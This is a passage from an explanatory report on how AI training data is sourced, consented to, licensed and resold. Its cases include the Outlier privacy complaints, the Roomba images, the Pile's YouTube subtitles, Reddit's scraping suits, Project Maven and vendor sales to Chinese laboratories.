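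The complaints concern trackers on the Outlier website, repeated identity checks by the company Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale AI allegedly never answered. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the recording showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one of these services, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters reported that the filings mention up to 19 trackers. A lawyer at noyb asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks a person is working on.

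Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters on 28 October. It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It described its screen recorder as a separate tool that is used on some projects and that contributors activate themselves. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

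*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Scale AI's notice on screen monitoring, dated 19 August 2026. In it, the company states that its legal basis for this monitoring under the GDPR is its legitimate interests, not consent. This basis requires weighing a firm's needs against the rights of the people concerned. Workers may refuse monitoring, but they then cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice covers only the screen recorder, not the trackers.

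A photograph at sign-up would not stop the Canadian who rents out an account, but repeated selfies might, which is a reason for some of the identity checks that noyb objects to. Trackers from TikTok or Facebook seem much less likely to help establish who is using an account, and Outlier's own policy describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing.

Scale AI's own documents establish much of what matters for provenance. According to Popular AI, the March 2026 privacy policy covers identity documents, selfies, facial measurements and activity records, and allows the company to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction. On monitored projects, the company can capture the screen about once a minute. The platform therefore holds detailed information about its workers even if regulators reject all five complaints. If the allegations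 are true, it also has enough data to nearly reconstruct their sessions.

Little of this seems to accompany the dataset, though that is again an inference from the policies and the Indian fieldwork. Some of it is also kept only briefly. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary screen images after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep screen video for 90 days. If the example order had gone through such a platform, an engineer who asked about row 612,345 a month after delivery would have been too late to get the images, but perhaps not a video. The worker might not get the records either, since noyb says four contributors asked for their own data and received no answer.

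### Identity, competence and working conditions

An outsider who asks who produced the data may want to know a person's name, whether that person could do the work, or how the platform treated them. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

To establish who made each choice, a platform needs an identity check, a log linking the choice to an account, and some evidence that the verified person was using the account at the time. None of this shows that the person understood the question. The laboratory can often use a code instead of the person's name.

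Competence requires different evidence from identity, such as qualifications, records of training on the project's instructions and results on test questions with known answers. A platform can collect test results without knowing anybody's name. One of the Kenyans who answered AlgorithmWatch's advertisement said that he did mathematics and chemistry on other people's accounts, and that good work kept those accounts from being suspended. If so, a competent worker was recorded under a false identity. Shared accounts also distort test results. If two people answer equal numbers of test questions on one account, and one gets 95 per cent right and the other 55 per cent, the platform sees one fairly good worker at 75 per cent.

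Evidence of working conditions is mainly in payroll, contracts and time records, including the hours spent waiting and the time allowed for each task. Platforms have some of these records, but their payment records show only what they paid to each account. One of the sellers AlgorithmWatch contacted claimed to have an account that paid $35 an hour. Under the terms in the reporters' advertisement, the worker would receive $14 of that, while the platform's records would show $35. The same gap can arise lawfully when a platform pays a subcontractor, which then pays its staff. Finding out what the worker received would require the subcontractor's payroll or, for a rented account, a statement from the worker.

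## Whose data it is and whether they agreed

Payroll records might show who labelled a photograph and what they earned, but not whether the person in the photograph agreed to be in the dataset. To find that out, a buyer has to know who the data subjects are, who owns the material and how it was obtained.

Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use of data about them. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it later. A licence is permission to copy or use a work on stated terms. The rights holder grants it, and may not be the person the work is about. Lawful access depends on how a firm got its copy, for instance whether it broke a contract with a website or bypassed a technical barrier.

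A buyer can have permission under copyright law to use data without having lawful access to it or the consent of the people it describes. Reddit's users keep ownership of their posts but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). If a woman posts about her brother's addiction, Reddit can therefore license the post to a laboratory without asking her again, even though her brother never consented. A laboratory that gets around a barrier to copy the post may lack lawful access, even if copyright law would have let it train on the text.

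### How data loses its permissions

A copy of the data doesn't show whether its holder has permission to use it, because permission is given to a particular party for a particular purpose. According to a court filing that Rijo describes, since July 2024 Reddit has served Google a less restrictive robots.txt file than it serves everyone else. A website uses this file to list the pages that automated visitors may fetch. Google may therefore copy a post that Microsoft's Bing may not, but the two copies would be identical. Copying also makes withdrawing consent less effective, because deleting a post from Reddit doesn't remove it from copies that other people have already made.

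Bundling puts material with different histories under one name. The Pile, a text collection that the non-profit EleutherAI released for anyone to download, combines video subtitles, European Parliament records, Wikipedia and the emails of Enron employees, which became public through a federal investigation. No single answer about permission could be right for all of these. The sources become harder to identify if a compiler adds the Pile to a larger collection with a new name, because a buyer then has to trace two sets of documents to learn that the collection includes the Enron emails.

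In the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and compared the creators' licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted licences at rates above 70 per cent and got them wrong at rates above 50 per cent. The group's *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the work to nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the source content in the widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A buyer who read only the finished dataset's licence would have missed most of those restrictions.

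Websites also change their terms after somebody has copied their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in common training collections. By 2024, websites' terms of service restricted the crawling of 45 per cent of C4, a collection that dates from 2019. These later restrictions do not affect the copies that laboratories already hold.

All three audits cover public data, so they can't show whether the private files that vendors sell are documented better or worse. They also mostly concern licences and crawling rules, which websites and dataset makers set. An audit could find every licence in order without showing whether the people in the data had agreed to its use.

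### The Roomba images, from the bathroom to Facebook

In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures of a woman on the toilet and of a young child, and the pictures ended up on social media. MIT Technology Review broke the story in December 2022 and later collected the testers' contracts. Its follow-up article, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), lets readers compare what the testers signed with what happened to the images at each link in the vendor chain.

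The images went first from people's homes to iRobot. The company recruited some of its testers through Betabound, a product-testing website, and testers reported getting gift cards worth $30 to $120. They signed an agreement of about 1,300 words that let iRobot use their images for several purposes, including "machine learning and object detection". The testers had therefore agreed to the recording and to some kind of training, and had in effect agreed on behalf of everyone else at home. iRobot said the agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's surroundings, including children.

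iRobot then sent images to Scale AI. The agreement allowed for outside vendors, which iRobot promised to vet and to bind to "strict confidentiality". Testers who read it could have known that other firms would process their data, though not necessarily which ones.

Scale AI's gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. The agreements that testers shared with the magazine did not mention that people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests meant for annotation had additional terms, but refused to release any agreements, citing legal reasons. Testers outside the United States had accepted a clause about processing in other countries. The agreement had no matching clause for American testers, several of whom were surprised that their data had gone abroad.

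Workers posted at least 15 of the images in private Facebook and Discord groups (PetaPixel, *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared*, 2022). No tester had agreed to this, and iRobot had promised confidentiality.

iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, emphasised that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. He also defended collecting such images as necessary for training the robots. The company ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. It said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not answer when asked whether it would notify other testers.

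Nearly a dozen testers contacted the magazine, though those who felt betrayed were presumably the most likely to get in touch. One of them, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly but objected to the controls that had let a contractor export the data. He had a point, because telling testers about the human labellers would have made their consent better informed but would not have stopped anyone from taking a screenshot.

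### YouTube subtitles in the Pile

The Roomba testers had signed agreements, but the people who made the videos behind one part of the Pile had no dealings with its compilers, as Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* found in 2024. The reporters matched the dataset's subtitles to 173,536 YouTube videos from more than 48,000 channels. They read companies' own research papers and posts to find out who had trained on the data, but could not compile a full list because many companies don't disclose what they use.

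EleutherAI's Sid Black had collected the subtitles with a script, using 495 search terms that included "cake recipe", "quantum chromodynamics" and "flat earth". The script fetched subtitles the way a viewer's browser does, although YouTube's terms prohibit automated access. It relied on code that another programmer had written for a university project and published. A subtitle could pass from a creator to YouTube, through that programmer's code into Black's dataset, then into the Pile and on to a laboratory, without anyone asking the creator's permission. None of the creators Proof News spoke to had known that their subtitles were taken.

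More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7 per cent, had since disappeared from YouTube, including videos by at least one creator who had deleted their entire online presence. The dataset also contains 146 videos of a talking parrot, whose caretaker pointed out that he imitates her voice.

Anthropic confirmed it had used the Pile for Claude. Its spokesperson said that YouTube subtitles were a very small part of the dataset, that YouTube's terms cover "direct use of its platform", and that questions about violations of those terms were for the Pile's authors. Salesforce said it had trained a model on the Pile for academic and research purposes and that the dataset was publicly available. The company later released the model to the public. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Databricks, Bloomberg and EleutherAI did not respond.

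Anthropic's distinction between using the Pile and using YouTube directly is legally plausible, since a firm that downloads the Pile never visits YouTube or accepts its terms. But by the same reasoning, a firm could avoid any condition on data by using a copy somebody else had made. The distinction also addresses only YouTube's terms. It doesn't settle whether copyright law required Anthropic to get a licence from the creators, or whether the creators in fact consented.

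### Data laundering and the argument from good faith

Critics call this data laundering, which means passing improperly obtained data through other parties so that the final user can treat it as clean and free of its original restrictions. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, described what he called an industrial-scale data laundering economy in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. The comparison with money laundering suggests that somebody took the data wrongfully and that the intermediaries exist to hide it.

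A laboratory that reuses a public dataset may not be hiding anything or acting in bad faith. EleutherAI gave the Pile away and described its parts in a paper, and Black published his script and search terms, which suggests they weren't trying to conceal the data's origins. Responding to the Proof News story, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that developers had used the Pile widely since before most people were interested in language models. A researcher who downloaded it in 2021 could honestly have believed that training on it was allowed.

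That belief may also have been correct. In lawsuits over books in the Pile, Meta, OpenAI and Bloomberg have argued fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Whether the exception applies can depend on how a company got its copies. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

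Public availability is a weaker defence if a company scraped the data itself. *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, reports that three groups of YouTube creators allege Apple bypassed YouTube's protections to scrape millions of videos. Apple argues that the videos were publicly accessible and wants the court to dismiss the case.

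Good faith affects how much a data user is to blame, and sometimes the damages, but it doesn't replace consent. It also depends on what the user could have found out. Anyone who downloaded the Pile could read a list of its parts, while a laboratory that buys an unlabelled file from a vendor has less basis for believing that people consented and more reason to ask where the data came from.

### Reddit against the scrapers and Perplexity

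Reddit is testing in court whether a company can be liable for data that it gets through a paid scraper. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 October, names three scraping services (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and Perplexity, a SerpApi customer that runs a chatbot that answers questions from web sources. Reddit alleges that the scrapers could not get past its defences, so they copied Reddit posts from Google's search results while posing as ordinary people. They allegedly opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

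Reddit's suit, as PPC Land describes it, also says that Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the post's text within hours. If the test worked as Reddit says, the text almost certainly reached Perplexity through Google, but the test alone doesn't show who scraped it.

The companies deny wrongdoing. *Reddit sues AI company over alleged 'industrial-scale' scraping of its users' comments* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Perplexity defending people's right to "freely and fairly access public knowledge" and Oxylabs arguing that no company should claim ownership of public data. SerpApi strongly disagreed with the allegations. Perplexity also says it has never trained AI models on content. Reddit's complaint is mainly about text Perplexity looks up to answer questions, so the case bears on training data only by analogy.

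In a motion described in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity's main defence was that a remarkable number of steps separated it from any misdeed, and that merely buying scraped data does not make a company liable.

On 31 July 2026 the court let most of Reddit's case against the scrapers go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit's central claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Here that technology is SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated visitors out of its search results. The scrapers argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else.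 It kept a claim of civil conspiracy but dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, along with one of the copyright-act claims.

The court kept Perplexity in the case because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself, through SerpApi's tool. That seems to leave open Perplexity's argument about mere buyers, which a laboratory could still make if it received a finished file and had no part in the scraping. The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so it has not found that anyone bypassed anything.

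The case is still pending. SerpApi answered on 28 August with antitrust counterclaims against Reddit. Perplexity has since dropped its attempt to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it, because Reddit objected to the firm's past work for Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. In July a California judge had reached a different result in a similar case, dismissing Google's suit against SerpApi. The judge held that getting past a block on public search results is not in itself copyright circumvention, as Southern (2026) reports in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*. Google may refile. The New York court said the two cases differed because Reddit had described the terms of its agreement with Google in more detail.

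Reddit's users wrote nearly all of the posts at stake, but none of them is a party to the suit. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that the users own the copyright in those posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google's site, not Reddit's. The court replied in effect that the law lets any injured person sue, and noted that Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts itself. It also took seriously the harm to users who delete posts about subjects like addiction or fertility, since scrapers can make the deletion ineffective. Reddit and its users share an interest in preventing that harm, but their interests are less clearly aligned on licensing. SerpApi's founder complained in a statement (SerpApi, 2026) that people had posted on Reddit freely and in good faith, and that Reddit now wanted to make money from their posts.

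Reddit's separate suit against Anthropic concerns direct visits to its site. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, citing 100,000 alleged visits by the company's bots. The ruling settled which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic broke the agreement. Still, it is in some tension with Anthropic's reply about YouTube. If terms of use bind a laboratory that visits a website but not one that downloads someone else's copy, laboratories have a legal reason to prefer downloading copies.

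### People who thought they were writing to a machine

Chatbot users may not know that other people will read what they write, unlike people who post on Reddit. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on 14 September that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, to rate the chatbot's replies. Part of their work is to help train ChatGPT to flatter people less.

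The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach them, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Cox saw internal documents and some of the prompts, so the project's existence is well established. The claim that users don't expect it has weaker support, because the report's direct evidence is the opinion of one person who works with the prompts. The claim is still plausible, since a user may have accepted terms that allow human review, much as the Roomba testers accepted machine learning, without expecting a stranger to read about their marriage.

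Removing the username gives only limited protection, because the text itself can still identify people. A nurse who asks for advice about a conflict at work may mention the hospital, the ward and a manager, who has not accepted any terms of service.

In these projects the laboratory supplies the personal data and the vendor's workers receive it, which makes withdrawal harder. Suppose the requests in the example order came from real chats. If one request appeared in ten comparisons, up to ten subcontractors could have a copy. If the user asked to withdraw the chat, the laboratory could delete its copy and write to the prime vendor, but the prime vendor doesn't know who the subcontractors are.

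Meta's contractors described a similar arrangement a year earlier. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that four people hired through training companies, including Outlier, repeatedly saw personal data while reading conversations with Meta's chatbot. Several saw phone numbers and email addresses, and two saw selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits what personal information contractors see and has rules for handling it, but said that on projects that tailor the chatbot to its users, contractors may access certain personal information under its published privacy policies and AI terms. On those projects, then, contractors saw personal data because the job required it, and the only consent Meta pointed to was the user's acceptance of those terms.

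### Material that may belong to other companies

A professional who builds training tasks can supply material they have no right to license. A former consultant, for instance, might turn an old client's spreadsheet into an exercise. She can agree to the use of her own work, but the spreadsheet may belong to the client or to her old employer, even if she changes the names in it.

Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that workers had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by 22 April 2026, following a data breach. Most of the allegations she lists concern the workers' own data. The plaintiffs claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recordings of job interviews to train AI models. They also allege that it trained clients' models on "materials potentially owned by other companies".

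Mercor said it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits" and would present the facts at the appropriate time. Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond. Meta paused its work with Mercor and said it was investigating the breach, but this does not indicate who owned the training material.

The word "potentially" matters here because the allegation, as reported, does not identify the companies or the documents. Outsiders would also find it hard to check. The owners of the material are not the ones suing, and a company whose old spreadsheet had become a training exercise would probably have no way of finding out, since the vendor and the laboratory keep the files private.

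## What the data is for and who buys it

A company that found its old spreadsheet in a training exercise would also want to know who bought the exercise and why. The people connected with the data may understand its purpose differently. The data subject shared it for their own reasons, the worker knows only what the platform says about the task, and the buyer may have a use in mind that neither would guess.

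The users and the buyer of a batch of chats can have different purposes. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took jobs from Mercor. In one job, she rated real users' conversations with a chatbot on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users appeared to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. The buyer presumably wanted to improve the chatbot, but not necessarily at teaching English.

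On an earlier project, Katya and several hundred others wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

Code names such as Project Lily, under which contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, let a firm assign and discuss work without mentioning the client or the purpose in every message. This isn't sinister in itself, since any company may want to hide an unreleased product. But a worker who knows only the code name can't later tell a regulator which model she worked on.

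The purpose of data can also change after it is collected. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor looked for start-up founders who could authorise access to a large body of working code, for testing AI models and possibly for training them. Mercor said a few had accepted, but it would not describe their contracts. The engineers who wrote that code to run a product may never learn of its second use.

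Chinese laboratories pay well for records of how people use software. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, the founder of a profitable app recalls a friend at DeepSeek advising him to sell his data instead. Industry insiders put the price of one record of a user's behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so 10,000 records would bring in 10 to 30 million yuan. These are quoted prices from unnamed people and aren't evidence of how many apps have sold their data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes some middlemen who resell access to language models to customers who think they are only buying answers, then log the customers' requests and sell the logs as training data.

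### Project Maven and Figure Eight

An early and well-documented case of a concealed purpose dates from 2017, when Google had a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven. The project was to help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The software first needed labelled images to learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart.

The Intercept (2019) revealed from internal emails that in October 2017 Google sent raw aerial images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a worker platform later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's workers marked the objects in the images, and Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month. According to leaked documents, the goal was a system that would let an official click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

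Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed in September 2018 that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose to show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said the platform usually gave a reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but not the company's name. Such a reason can be accurate but omit anything a worker might object to.

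It also matters who describes the purpose. Google told Fortune (2018) that its technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That is hard to reconcile with helping analysts choose targets, since the person reviewing a flagged image may be choosing a target. If Figure Eight had passed on Google's description, the workers would have known about the military client but might have been too reassured about the work.

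Google's employees found out about the project in 2018. Some openly challenged the leadership and several resigned. Google then announced it would not renew the work after the first phase. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. The contrast suggests that knowing the purpose made protest possible, but Google's employees also worked near their colleagues and had much better job prospects.

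### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Who buys the data became a political issue in August 2026. On 5 August, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to *The $500M Side Door*, an account of the report in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says the figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments. The executives presumably know what their own companies spend, but they would have had to guess at their rivals' spending.

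Forbes also reported that Mercor got about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories and had hired a manager for the region. It reported that AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet laboratory executives. Mercor declined to comment, and the other two said they do not disclose customers. None of them denied the sales, which did not break any American rule.

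These figures account for only part of the $500 million. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year and was growing, so its second-quarter revenue must have been between $307 million and $614 million. Two per cent of that is $6 million to $12 million, or $25 million to $49 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's minimum of $50 million brings the total to at most about $100 million, a fifth of the estimate. Unless the estimate is too high, the rest would have to come from additional AfterQuery sales, or from Surge and others.

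On 4 December the Russian business site RB.RU, citing Forbes, reported that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, had also criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has such clients, but said they account for less than 1 per cent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This lower figure could be correct if it covers a different period. Mercor seems to want more of this business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

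It is harder to establish what the Chinese laboratories bought. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in an investigation published on 11 November, but warned that the evidence and the type of work varied between them. According to EconoTimes's summary, ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. In a September guide, Mercor describes training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 1,928 tasks, which raised its success rate on a separate test from 16 to 27 per cent. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba, and a vendor can train a copy of an openly released model without its maker's involvement. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge greatly improved models from the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, but this is an outsider's judgement.

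Not every American vendor takes part in this trade, and some vendors elsewhere do. Scale AI walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, while Australia's Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to The Information. The reports complicate the finding in *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) that China and the United States largely rely on separate annotation systems. That finding may still hold for simple labelling, but not for expert data.

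### Exclusive sale and resale

Laboratories can know as little about a vendor's other customers as workers know about the client. A vendor can sell the same data to as many customers as it likes unless it has agreed to an exclusive sale, in which it promises not to sell the data to anyone else.

Exclusive RL environments sell for four to five times the ordinary price, which Dagher takes as a sign of how much laboratories value data that their rivals lack. The price also reflects the other sales the vendor gives up. If an environment sells for $100,000 without exclusivity and $450,000 with it, a vendor that expects five ordinary buyers earns more by refusing the exclusive deal, because extra copies cost almost nothing to make. According to Roko's Basilisk, the vendors' most profitable product is data built for one laboratory and then resold, and Chinese laboratories are its most eager buyers.

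A laboratory that pays for exclusivity relies on a promise about sales it can't see, and the promise may cover less than the laboratory thinks. A vendor can work out grading rules on a custom project for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use the same methods to make a standard package for several buyers. A rival that buys the package gets something very similar, and the vendor may not have broken its contract.

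Firms further down the chain can sell copies too. If a subcontractor in the example order sold its 20,000 comparisons again, neither the laboratory nor the prime vendor would have any record of the sale. The new buyer might pay extra for exclusive rights to data that had already been sold.

Theft can also undermine exclusivity. According to Kannegieter, data from Mercor was allegedly on sale for $1 million on non-exclusive terms after the company was breached in March 2026. The asking price was less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day (more than $1.5 million). Kannegieter cautions that it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data. If some of it was, any laboratory that had paid for exclusivity could no longer be sure it was the only holder.

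Laboratories also worry about leaks to a vendor's owner. Google planned to leave Scale AI for this reason after Meta invested in it, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

Resale also makes faults harder to correct. Suppose two laboratories buy the same environment, and one discovers that the environment's grader accepts wrong answers. That laboratory can stop using the environment and demand a refund, but it can't warn the other buyer, because only the vendor knows who that is. The vendor has a commercial reason not to tell the other buyer about the fault.

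### Know-your-customer duties for vendors

Dagher proposes that data vendors, like banks, be required to establish who their customers are before doing business with them. The American government would bar vendors from selling directly to listed Chinese AI developers. Before any other sale, a vendor would have to establish the customer's real ownership and its plans for training on the data. Vendors that disregarded clear signs of trouble could be held liable.

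The proposal builds on a Justice Department programme that has restricted the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to China since 2025. That programme excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it doesn't cover most expert-made training data. The president would declare the supply of AI development services to certain countries a national emergency, and the department would then write a rule covering products such as RL environments and experts' worked solutions.

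A year earlier, Hovde (2025) made a milder proposal in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, which was for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to monitor the industry, including foreign investment in American vendors. Part of the security case is that China is trying to protect its own data while acquiring as much foreign data as possible, according to *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Dagher notes that China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of training data.

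Dagher argues that checking data vendors' customers is practical because there are only a handful and they are well known. Data is still hard to control, since a file can cross a border in seconds, but Dagher replies that smuggling hasn't persuaded anyone to give up controls on chips. American law also offers whistleblowers bounties of 10 to 30 per cent for reporting violations, which Dagher thinks would work well in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors.

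The argument about customers is convincing for direct sales, but less so when a copy passes through a reseller or subcontractor. The industry's secrecy weakens the whistleblower argument. Katya could not have reported a sale to a banned laboratory, because she knew the buyer only as "the client". The likely whistleblowers are the vendors' sales staff and managers, who are far fewer and have more to lose.

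Others object that restrictions would damage trade. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that American firms offer expert work and Chinese firms offer cheap, large-scale labelling, so splitting the market would raise costs for everyone. It was responding to the congressman Michael McCaul, who had said that vendors wanting American government contracts should stop working for Chinese laboratories (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

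The newspaper has an obvious interest, but its argument has some merit. Restrictions would probably also speed up the growth of Chinese vendors. One of them reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Those orders equal only 6 per cent of what Chinese laboratories reportedly spend with American vendors, so a ban would hurt the laboratories for now. Dagher expects only to raise China's costs, which seems achievable for at least a few years.

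The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that export restrictions would harm American open-source developers, because only two or three laboratories could afford expert networks of their own. A ban on Chinese sales wouldn't stop American developers from buying, so the harm would have to be indirect. It might occur if vendors needed Chinese revenue to make standard datasets worth producing. That is plausible for AfterQuery but much less so for Mercor, which gets 2 per cent or less of its revenue from China.

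The proposal would exempt public datasets, partly because American law protects free speech and limits the president's power to regulate informational materials. Dagher's rule would apply to data made as a service to a customer's specification. It is unclear whether it would also cover standard packages that a vendor designs itself and sells to several laboratories, since these are neither custom work nor open to the public. Excluding them would leave out the product that Chinese laboratories reportedly want most.

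Know-your-customer duties would at least require vendors to record each buyer and its stated purpose. But vendors would keep those records for the government, and workers and data subjects would learn nothing from them. A buyer could also give its purpose as "training a general model", which would be true of almost every order.

### Whether workers should know

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. Without that knowledge they can't refuse work they object to. This matters even to people who don't think military work is wrong, since someone who would gladly label drone images for her own country's air force might refuse to do it for another's.

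The right to know helps workers less when they can't afford to refuse the work. Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when Mercor cancelled her first project. She accepted her next offer, which came with an introductory call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Clients have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and Google could hardly have told them about a military project without making it public. But a platform can describe the kind of work without naming the client, such as "image analysis for a military customer". If even that reveals too much, the client can pay for vetted staff. The need for secrecy therefore seems a better reason to choose different workers than to keep the existing ones uninformed.

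Workers who know what the data is for could also give biased answers. A labeller who opposes drone strikes might deliberately leave people unlabelled in an image, and someone comparing two chatbots might favour the one made by a company they like. A vendor can reduce bias in chatbot comparisons by hiding which model wrote which answer, and can still tell workers before they accept the job that their choices will train a commercial chatbot.

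Refusals create a different bias, because they change who is left to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers prefer the more cautious of two answers, but 200 of those 600 leave when the vendor reveals that the client makes weapons. The remaining 800 are evenly split, so a model trained on their answers no longer learns to prefer caution. Losing those workers hardly matters if the task is drawing boxes around trucks, but it could seriously distort preference data. The client could recruit replacements with views similar to those of the workers who left, at some cost. If it conceals the purpose instead, it keeps the original sample, but it uses the judgement of 200 people who would have refused to take part had they known.

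The buyer may not know every future use either. The Maven images had a specific purpose, but preference comparisons usually train a general model, which the laboratory might license to an army years later. A vendor can disclose only what is known when the work begins: the kind of client, the kind of model, any military or surveillance use already planned, and whether the vendor may resell the work.

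## What datasheets and disclosure laws record

A vendor willing to disclose the planned use of its data needs a standard place to record it. The best-known is the datasheet, a document in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about its purpose, contents, collection and use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with one. This is still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, recommends that companies add a training dataset to their registry only if it has a datasheet.

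The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where even a simple capacitor has one listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. International standards specify how manufacturers should test these components, and nearly 20,000 experts help write such standards. A buyer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can also test the capacitor, but the buyer of a dataset has to rely much more on the document, because a file of preference comparisons doesn't show what the workers were paid.

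### The questions

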